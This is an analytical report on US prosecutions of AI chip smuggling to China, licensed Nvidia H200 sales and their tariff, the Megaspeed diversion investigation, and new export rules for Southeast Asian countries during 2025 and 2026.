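Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Gatekeeper could supply research institutes or military users, though probably not the largest training clusters. Nobody has publicly linked the PLA's requests for small numbers of chips to the chips in these cases.

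### Whom the government chose to charge

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people who ran a small company in El Monte. By March 2026 the cases had grown, and prosecutors charged a co-founder of a publicly traded manufacturer. Rozhavsky said that month that stopping export violations was among the FBI's highest priorities.

The prosecutions have concentrated on individuals and small intermediaries. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain, but the big companies in these cases appear in court papers as deceived sellers or sources of information. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia, Lenovo or Super Micro. This is partly because criminal violations of export controls must be willful, and a company that only asked too few questions has probably not acted willfully. BIS could still impose a civil fine, as it did on Cadence, but it has announced none against the sellers in these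 six cases.

Whether sellers can be trusted to police their customers is disputed. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, drew a pessimistic lesson from the server indictment. The case supports that view because the alleged organizers included a member of the manufacturer's board, who knew what the compliance staff would look for. In the Georgia case, however, an employee at the seller questioned the odd list of email recipients, and the user failed a separate check by Nvidia. Voluntary checks seem to work against clumsy outsiders but much less well against insiders.

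Nvidia told The Wire China that it mainly sells to well-known partners who help it follow the rules. Server makers and resellers deal with the final customer, so much of the checking is outside Nvidia's direct control. For the same reason, Grunewald directed his questions about Gatekeeper at Lenovo.

BIS was losing experienced staff while prosecutors gave chip cases more attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the Trump administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress, and The Wire China described a steady exodus of staff since the start of 2025. The White House had requested a much larger BIS budget for 2026, but even with more money, an agency cannot quickly replace an investigator who knows the trade and speaks Mandarin.

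Investigators therefore depend heavily on tips. An informant led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, and the two companies reported the Georgia orders. Grunewald supports a bipartisan bill to reward people who report export violations, possibly with a share of the penalty. Rewards could uncover more cases cheaply, because smuggling on this scale needs warehouse workers, drivers, bookkeepers and translators, any of whom might report it. They would also attract false reports, which a smaller staff would have to sort through.

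### What the number of cases can and cannot measure

Prosecutors announced six cases in 14 months, but the charges came months or years after the conduct. They filed the Georgia complaint almost two years after the last failed order, and announced the Earthmade charges at least 21 months after the alleged sales ended. All the shipments and orders in the six original announcements date from 2025 or earlier, so these cases provide almost no evidence of how much smuggling took place in 2026.

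The number of cases also depends on how likely smugglers are to be caught. Suppose 100 networks operate in one year and the government finds 2% of them, bringing two cases. If the number of networks then falls to 50 and better tips raise the detection rate to 6%, there will be three cases, so prosecutions will rise by half even though smuggling has fallen by half. An increase of that size in the detection rate is quite possible, because more FBI agents have been assigned and a single informant can expose a whole warehouse. If BIS keeps losing staff, prosecutions could instead fall while smuggling grows.

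Rule changes also affect the count, because some Chinese companies that would once have turned to smugglers for H200s may now buy them through licensed sales. The newer Blackwell chips remain restricted, and Reuters reported in early 2026 that a senior official believed DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on them.

The cases that reach court are probably not typical. Smugglers who discuss China in group chats, or pay a ransom to an undercover agent, are easier to convict than those who keep quiet. Heim found it striking that the Houston network had operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active, and wondered how many others there were. A careful network in Malaysia that never buys directly from an American seller may leave little evidence for investigators.

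Adding up the dollar figures is no more reliable. The totals announced for the server, Earthmade, Georgia and Gatekeeper cases come to about $3.1 billion, and the server case makes up 80% of that, with $2.5 billion in purchases. The sum falls to about $1.1 billion if the server case is counted as only the $510 million that prosecutors specifically say went to China. That still includes the $170 million Georgia order, which never shipped, and the Gatekeeper chips that agents seized before export.

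## Licensed sales to China during the smuggling crackdown, December 2025 to autumn 2026

While prosecutors pursued people for sending AI chips to China without a license, the Trump administration changed its mind several times about which chips to license. In April 2025, it blocked sales of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. In July, it agreed to license them again, and in August, Nvidia promised the government 15% of the revenue. The plan collapsed when China told companies not to buy the H20, according to CryptoCap's *US Democrat senators attack Trump approval of Nvidia's H200 chip sales*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then asked to sell China a weakened version of the newer Blackwell chip. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer warned that this was too risky, and President Trump refused.

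Because a payment to the Treasury does not change a chip's computing power, the August deal made sense on security grounds only if officials had already decided that the H20 was safe enough to sell.

### December 8, 2025

Trump announced a much larger concession on December 8, 2025, the same day that prosecutors made Operation Gatekeeper public (Department of Justice, *Operation Gatekeeper*, list of press conference participants, 2025). He wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and that the United States would receive 25% (reproduced in TrumpDailyPosts, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, 2025). He complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that the approval did not cover Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

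The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware put its performance at roughly six times that of the H20. Earlier that day, the Justice Department had announced that exporting H100s and H200s to China was "strictly prohibited." This was a slight exaggeration, since companies could apply for a license, but BIS would almost certainly have refused.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, the same as the H100's. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also named as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably chose the TPP limit to fit it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is far above that limit, at about 36,000.

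Selling China the previous generation of chips while withholding the newest resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

For each product, BIS also limited the total computing power a company can export to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

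An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves the country, though it can test a sample from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the tests would verify "performance and security," but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm that the chip's capabilities don't exceed those stated in the application. The tests could expose an exporter that tried to ship a more powerful chip under an H200 license, but they give no information about the buyer.

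BIS relies mostly on paperwork to control who uses the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user or for weapons work, and that no such user will get remote access. The Chinese buyer describes its physical security and how it screens its customers. The exporter also gives BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

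BIS added conditions for buyers that rent out computing power. Neither they nor their customers may transfer the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing such a model for anyone to download, which is how PLA units can obtain DeepSeek's models. But the condition applies only where the buyer or user provides cloud services, so a laboratory that bought H200s purely for its own research would not be subject to it.

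In 2022, BIS restricted chip exports to all of China, largely because it doubted that anyone could reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones. It did not explain in its January 2026 rule why a Chinese company's assurances had become more trustworthy. It said it would routinely check exporters' certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but its ability to investigate inside China was still limited.

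More licensed trade also means more conditions to police, and Morrison Foerster expected the new policy to increase the pressure on enforcement. Congress raised BIS's 2026 budget by 23%, or $44 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The White House had asked for an increase almost three times as large.

### Turning the 25% into a tariff

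Trump did not explain in December how the government would collect its share, as TechCentral.ie noted. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose a tariff on imports instead. It worked in three steps:

1. Under the January rule, only chips exported from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and BIS still presumes that it will deny a direct shipment from the Taiwanese factories to China. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first.
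2. On January 14, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. He exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, public agencies and most other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips that are passing through.
3. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they send the goods abroad again, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out.

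Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists the H200 and MI325X among the affected chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff and the export rule use the same performance thresholds.

A 25% tariff may not equal 25% of sales, because the duty is based on a chip's declared value at import. If a company declares a chip at $20,000 and then sells it to a Chinese customer for $25,000, the $5,000 duty is 20% of the sale price.

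The legal basis was a 1962 trade law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In the proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump argued that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on foreign suppliers. The main text mentions neither China nor the H200. The argument may support a tariff on chips that Americans use, but taxing chips on their way to China does little to reduce American dependence on Taiwanese factories. For the chips bound for China, the security finding mainly gave the government a legal way to collect its share.

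### Security arguments for and against

Officials defended the sales on security grounds too. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump had concluded selling H200s carried a lower risk because China's Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. His advisers had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, supported the sales as a way to bring American competition to Huawei's home market. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

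The critics focused on China's total computing power. Lawmakers asked the Commerce Department for details of each license within 48 hours of its approval and wrote that companies were using the H200 to build "frontier AI systems with military applications," according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. Michael Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the decision was part of a more dovish approach that undermined the United States in its competition with China. The Democratic senators cited the new smuggling cases as evidence of how valuable the chips were.

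The senators' point is a problem for the Huawei argument. Chinese buyers had been paying smugglers large premiums for Nvidia chips, which they would have had little reason to do if they could get equally good Chinese ones. Huawei's best systems may well have matched the H200, but if so, Huawei was probably not making enough of them. In that case, American sales would add to China's computing power as well as take customers from Huawei.

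The administration's plan also had conflicting aims. Nvidia would have to sell a great many chips to weaken Huawei, but the volume limit and supply certifications were meant to limit sales.

In late 2025, BIS responded to trade negotiations with China by suspending a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, concluded that the government was increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool instead of mainly for security. The 2018 export control law allows both purposes, but if the government is willing to trade a control for something else, it will have a harder time presenting that control as necessary.

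### Are the chips too dangerous to export?

The new policy weakened the claim that any H200 in China is dangerous. It also covers less powerful chips, including the H100s and A100s in the Florida and Houston smuggling cases. Officials could still argue that the chips are dangerous in unlimited numbers or when held by the wrong users.

FOX 13 soon asked the US attorney in Tampa what the new policy meant for the Florida case, according to its report *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports*.

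In a Houston court, lawyers for one of the two remaining Gatekeeper defendants argued that records of Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department together "represent the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes" defendants. He had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged. On June 15, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt postponed it and withdrew his demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

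The prosecutors' legal answer is that the shipments were unlicensed at the time, and that the alleged scheme ended more than six months before Trump's post.

A jury might still find the case less serious. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the policy at the time. Aaron Zelinsky, another former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls."

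### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered restricting these sales by law. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks championed, would have made chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters tried to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passed in December 2025.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House backing and that negotiators dropped it. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks alleged that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill and press him to abandon it. He then asked Huang why he was now in favor. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

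BIS adopted a similar requirement a month after the GAIN AI Act failed, when it made exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. The main difference is that BIS can drop a licensing condition at any time, while only Congress could have repealed the act.

### What Nvidia sold

Trump had written that China's leader, Xi Jinping, "responded positively" to the H200 offer. But within days, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips," citing news reports that China preferred its own chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

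Sales were slow to start. On February 24, 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed two days later that it had licenses to sell small amounts but had no revenue from them. In early March, the Financial Times reported that the company had stopped making H200s for China and moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips. Less than two weeks later, Huang said Nvidia had licenses for many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

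By mid-May, the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had shipped. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributed the delay to both American export rules and Beijing's security concerns. The US government was worried about what China would do with the chips, and the Chinese government was worried about relying on them.

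Sales then rose sharply. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had evidently relaxed its opposition, at least for some buyers.

Nvidia did not say how many chips this was. In the second Gatekeeper order, a mixture of H100s and H200s cost about $23,000 per chip, and the large smuggling deals of 2024 cost about $50,000 per chip, including the server. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy between 48,000 and 104,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 was equivalent to 35,000 chips per quarter, so the licensed trade in a single quarter was probably larger than their estimate for an average quarter of 2024. In dollars, it was more than twice the $1 billion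 that the Financial Times had counted over three months in 2025.

Licensed sales in that quarter may have added more to China's total computing power than smuggling did. The licensed chips are less worrying as a source of computing power for military users, if the buyers' assurances are true.

On November 17, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had issued new restrictions on advanced chips the day before, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US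 Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace."

Senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia after Huang resigned, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Huang was back as chief executive by the December hearing, but Nvidia had not resumed the sales. The US government was still willing to license H200s for China case by case.

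## The Megaspeed investigation, 2024 to December 2026

Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China during a scandal over Megaspeed, a customer that had apparently never needed a license. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, rents out computing power and has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips since 2023. US officials suspect it of sending some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no court has ruled on it. In November 2026, two members of President Trump's cabinet clashed over the affair, and Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive because of it.

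### A new company and a very large customer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it took its current name in March 2023, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023 and is not related to Jensen Huang. Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company, then took over all the shares. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

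The headquarters rule, which requires a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, took effect the same month as the Swiftdata takeover. The timing proves nothing, but the rule did not apply to a company with Singaporean owners, so the legality of Megaspeed's purchases depended on who really controlled it.

Nvidia's compliance staff investigated and concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, a spokesman said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, former US officials told the newspaper that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should still have disqualified it as a customer.

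Bloomberg found that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and that Megaspeed had become the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 per chip, roughly the price in the big smuggling deals of 2024, that would be about 92,000 chips.

### Renting chips and re-exporting them

Chinese companies could use Megaspeed's chips without anyone smuggling them. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, US law did not clearly forbid Chinese companies to rent Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia over the internet, but flying the same servers to Shenzhen without a license was an illegal re-export. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers therefore doesn't show that it diverted chips.

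The legality of Megaspeed's dealings with the Chinese technology company Alibaba is harder to determine. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If Apex only lent money or paid in advance for computing time, the arrangement was probably lawful. If Apex was in effect buying the servers, the headquarters rule would have applied because Apex is Chinese-owned, even if the servers never left Malaysia.

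Journalists first suspected diversion because Megaspeed's hardware imports seemed too large for its data centers. Bloomberg found a gap between the imports and the company's declared data center capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Such comparisons rely on electricity. If a new Nvidia chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10,000 chips need 20 megawatts, and a company with only 10 megawatts cannot be running them all. The rest could be in China or in a warehouse waiting for data center space.

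The Information reported that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years, the largest figure for diversion. Rogelberg (2026) repeats the $7.5 billion figure in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*. Bloomberg could trace only $4.6 billion of imports, but its figure is a minimum, so both could be right. Neither the US government nor a court has endorsed the higher figure.

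### From monitoring to a criminal case

The Commerce and Justice Departments gave the government's chronology in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published in mid-November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring of possible chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

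The statement leaves out an episode that The New York Times had reported a week earlier and that *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the rules. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

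Accounts of the pause differ. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) says the same newspaper reported that Kessler abruptly stopped the investigation after Nvidia intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause only to the Justice Department. Such a request could be innocent, since prosecutors may not want a parallel inquiry questioning their witnesses. But the timing gave Nvidia's critics good reason to ask whether the company had influenced the people collecting its records as evidence.

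Teter also called Kessler in late summer 2025 to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Singapore confirmed that it was examining whether Megaspeed had broken local law, but did not say which law, and Malaysia said it was monitoring the company's compliance, according to Thairath Online. American chip controls are not part of Singapore's law, and in its earlier server case Singapore had charged the defendants with fraud. Its Megaspeed inquiry was still open in late November 2026.

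Megaspeed told reporters in an email that it complied with "the laws of all relevant countries, including US export controls." On November 12, 2026, it announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and check its compliance independently. It also said that Alice Huang had left the company on August 30, 2025.

### Imports after the cutoff

Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that Commerce allowed. But Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

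The import records show that Megaspeed got some of Nvidia's newest chips, GB300s, five months after Nvidia cut it off. Replacement parts are unlikely to explain so many chips in one month. The New York Times had reported in October that Megaspeed stopped buying in July, which now looks wrong or incomplete. The records do not show that Nvidia broke its own ban, since its chips mostly reach customers through server makers and another company could have delivered the GB300s. Nor was it necessarily illegal for a Singapore-owned company to bring them into Malaysia.

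Bloomberg also found that the evidence Nvidia gave the government left out 50,000 of the chips that hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Nobody has shown that Nvidia omitted them deliberately, and the omission does not mean the chips are in China.

Nvidia's public assurances were more confident than its figures justified. In October 2025, spokesman John Rizzo said that employees had visited Megaspeed's sites that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that it was running "a small commercial cloud." Megaspeed was, however, the largest buyer in the region. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. It also said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

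In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Nvidia declined to comment on the two operators' statements.

The reason for the June ban is also unclear. In about August 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, and that she was "not as important" there as she claimed. But the ban came four months before The New York Times published its investigation, and only a month after Commerce asked for Nvidia's records.

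### Treasury against Commerce

Administration officials disagreed about whether BIS should put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Officials at the White House and in the intelligence agencies had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the fall of 2025, according to Curi and Caputo's unnamed sources. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had also overseen a memo about Megaspeed that Lutnick received. The sources said Lutnick spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts because he worried about escalating the trade war with China.

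On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly answered that he did not know and would look into it. Eight days later, Bessent made the disagreement public on CNBC. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had favored a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client, and said that anyone at the company responsible for chips reaching China should answer for it (Stanciuc, *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China*, 2026).

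Formally, a committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its regular members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. If Bessent's account is right, Commerce could hold up a listing that two of the other three regular members wanted.

The delay may have mattered a great deal. If Megaspeed had gone on the list in the summer of 2025, the GB300s that arrived in November would have needed a license, which BIS would probably have refused. Agencies sometimes delay a public listing to avoid warning a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the agents' visit in June 2025. Lutnick's critics attribute the delay to concern about the trade war, a diplomatic reason. The 2018 export control law allows for such reasons, but this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that keeping such chips from China comes first.

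Bessent's side of the dispute was concerned with more than smuggling. Rogelberg relays a New York Times report that administration officials had asked the American cloud company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to China's Tencent. Kessler told them that Lutnick objected because a cancellation would hold up 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Such leasing was a form of remote access, so the officials already saw a security problem in a business that nobody had accused of smuggling.

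### Two weeks in November

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

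The joint statement appeared on Monday, November 16, alongside BIS's new restrictions on chip exports, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The two departments said in the statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reports, which they did not identify, and praised Lutnick's department for its work on the case.

On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other firms to the Entity List, 17 months after the end-use check. License applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven firms are helping to divert advanced chips or will do so in future. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not allege in the rule that any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a firm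 because of a risk, whereas prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation.

Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang hours earlier, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The administration was thus helping Huang return while investigating one of Nvidia's biggest customers. A Justice Department official said on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

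### What Huang admitted and denied

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, two days after House lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours behind closed doors. His main admission, made to the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was about smuggling in general: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" inside (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He now placed the problem further down the supply chain, after other companies had built Nvidia's chips into their computers.

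Huang admitted much less about Megaspeed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to buyers it thought were sending them on to China or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing this, but acknowledged that recent press reports raised further questions.

These denials concern knowledge and leave open whether Megaspeed diverted anything. Knowledge matters most in a criminal case, but the 2025 Cadence settlement rested on awareness of a high probability that goods were going to a prohibited buyer. Investigators may therefore care less about what Huang believed than about which warning signs Nvidia had seen.

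Huang also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that she was a spy, and said the government had never briefed him about her. He told Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, that he had first heard of the suspicion from a recent newspaper story. Gallego called that "astounding," according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang also said that Megaspeed's ownership was not the reason for the "no sell" listing.

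Senators of both parties spoke about security in nearly the same terms but used it to attack different targets. Scott opened by saying that nothing was more important than security, and described AI as a race that would decide whether the country kept its "sovereignty and dominance." He moved directly from smuggling to Chinese developers who use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called both unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grouping them made sense if AI was a race, since a rented chip trains a model as well as a smuggled one, but it conflated a crime with a business that had been largely lawful until two weeks earlier.

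Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, focused on the Chinese military, saying she had never met an American who wanted it to use American AI technology against the United States. She accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, objected to licensed sales as well as smuggling. Huang argued that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad where the government permits it, and she called that position "totally unacceptable." Trump had approved such sales a year earlier, so her criticism also applied to his policy.

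Huang used the same language, telling the committee that national security came first and that the world's AI should run on American technology. The second point is also the argument for selling China more chips. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Relying on the seller's count

Five days after the hearing, prosecutors in the Super Micro server case alleged that the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and the allegation is unproven. But it suggests that asking Nvidia what a customer has bought could miss some purchases, because these servers came from Super Micro.

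Investigators measure diversion by subtracting the chips they can find from the chips a company has bought. If a customer has bought 90,000 chips and inspectors find 40,000, then 50,000 are missing. But if the seller reports only 40,000 purchases, inspectors who find 40,000 will see nothing wrong. An honest mistake in the purchase count distorts the result as much as a lie. A count that was 50,000 chips too low could therefore have hidden a very large diversion, or made a harmless stockpile look like a diversion once somebody noticed the discrepancy.

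Bloomberg had a separate figure to check in Malaysian customs records. BIS could make similar comparisons without relying on Nvidia, and it can also subpoena server makers. Customs data also have gaps, especially where smugglers mislabel cargo, but a smuggler would have to falsify them separately from the sales records.

Nvidia's cooperation was still useful. The company stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the request for its records, long before the government restricted Megaspeed. Its checks had also helped expose the buyers in the Georgia smuggling case. The two cases may have gone differently because the Georgia buyers were strangers placing a first order, while Megaspeed was an established partner that had already spent billions. A seller has more to lose by questioning such a customer, and more past decisions to defend.

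Nvidia now has a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and a system called Fleet Intelligence to help identify and locate its chips. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the system. When asked about companies that rent computing power to others, possibly including the Chinese military, he said the final users were hard to identify because "they're not my customers."

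## New limits on third countries, remote use and chip location, 2025 to December 2026

A data-center company in Malaysia can undermine the chip controls by shipping its servers to China or by letting a Chinese company use them over the internet. Inspectors who check where the chips are may catch the first but not the second, because rented chips stay where their owner said they would be. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, made it harder to get chips into five countries and limited who could rent them afterward. Congress was also considering a bill that would make exporters keep track of where their chips are.

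### Licenses for five more countries

Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between parties inside those countries. In the rule, BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." It calls the chips "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order replaces "artificial intelligence" in official language.

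US officials can now question a buyer before the chips leave. Previously, a local company in Malaysia could usually buy H100s without US approval, and officials learned about the buyer only if something went wrong. The Malaysian shell company that took delivery of 2,400 H100s in 2024 would have had to explain itself in an application. It might still have been approved, since it had a website and space in a real data center. BIS had only one officer for the region as of 2025, so it could visit few applicants.

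The public evidence is stronger for some of the five countries than for others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand recur in the smuggling routes alleged in the six federal prosecutions, but Indonesia and Brazil are not named in those routes. C4ADS traced some diverted shipments through India, which is not on the list. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

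BIS formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, 18 months after promising to. Morrison Foerster notes that this restored the older license requirements, whose legal status had been unclear since May 2025, for countries on the government's security, missile and arms embargo lists. The new policy has no national caps like the Biden rule's limit of 50,000 chips per country, which would have restricted the damage if officials approved a dishonest buyer.

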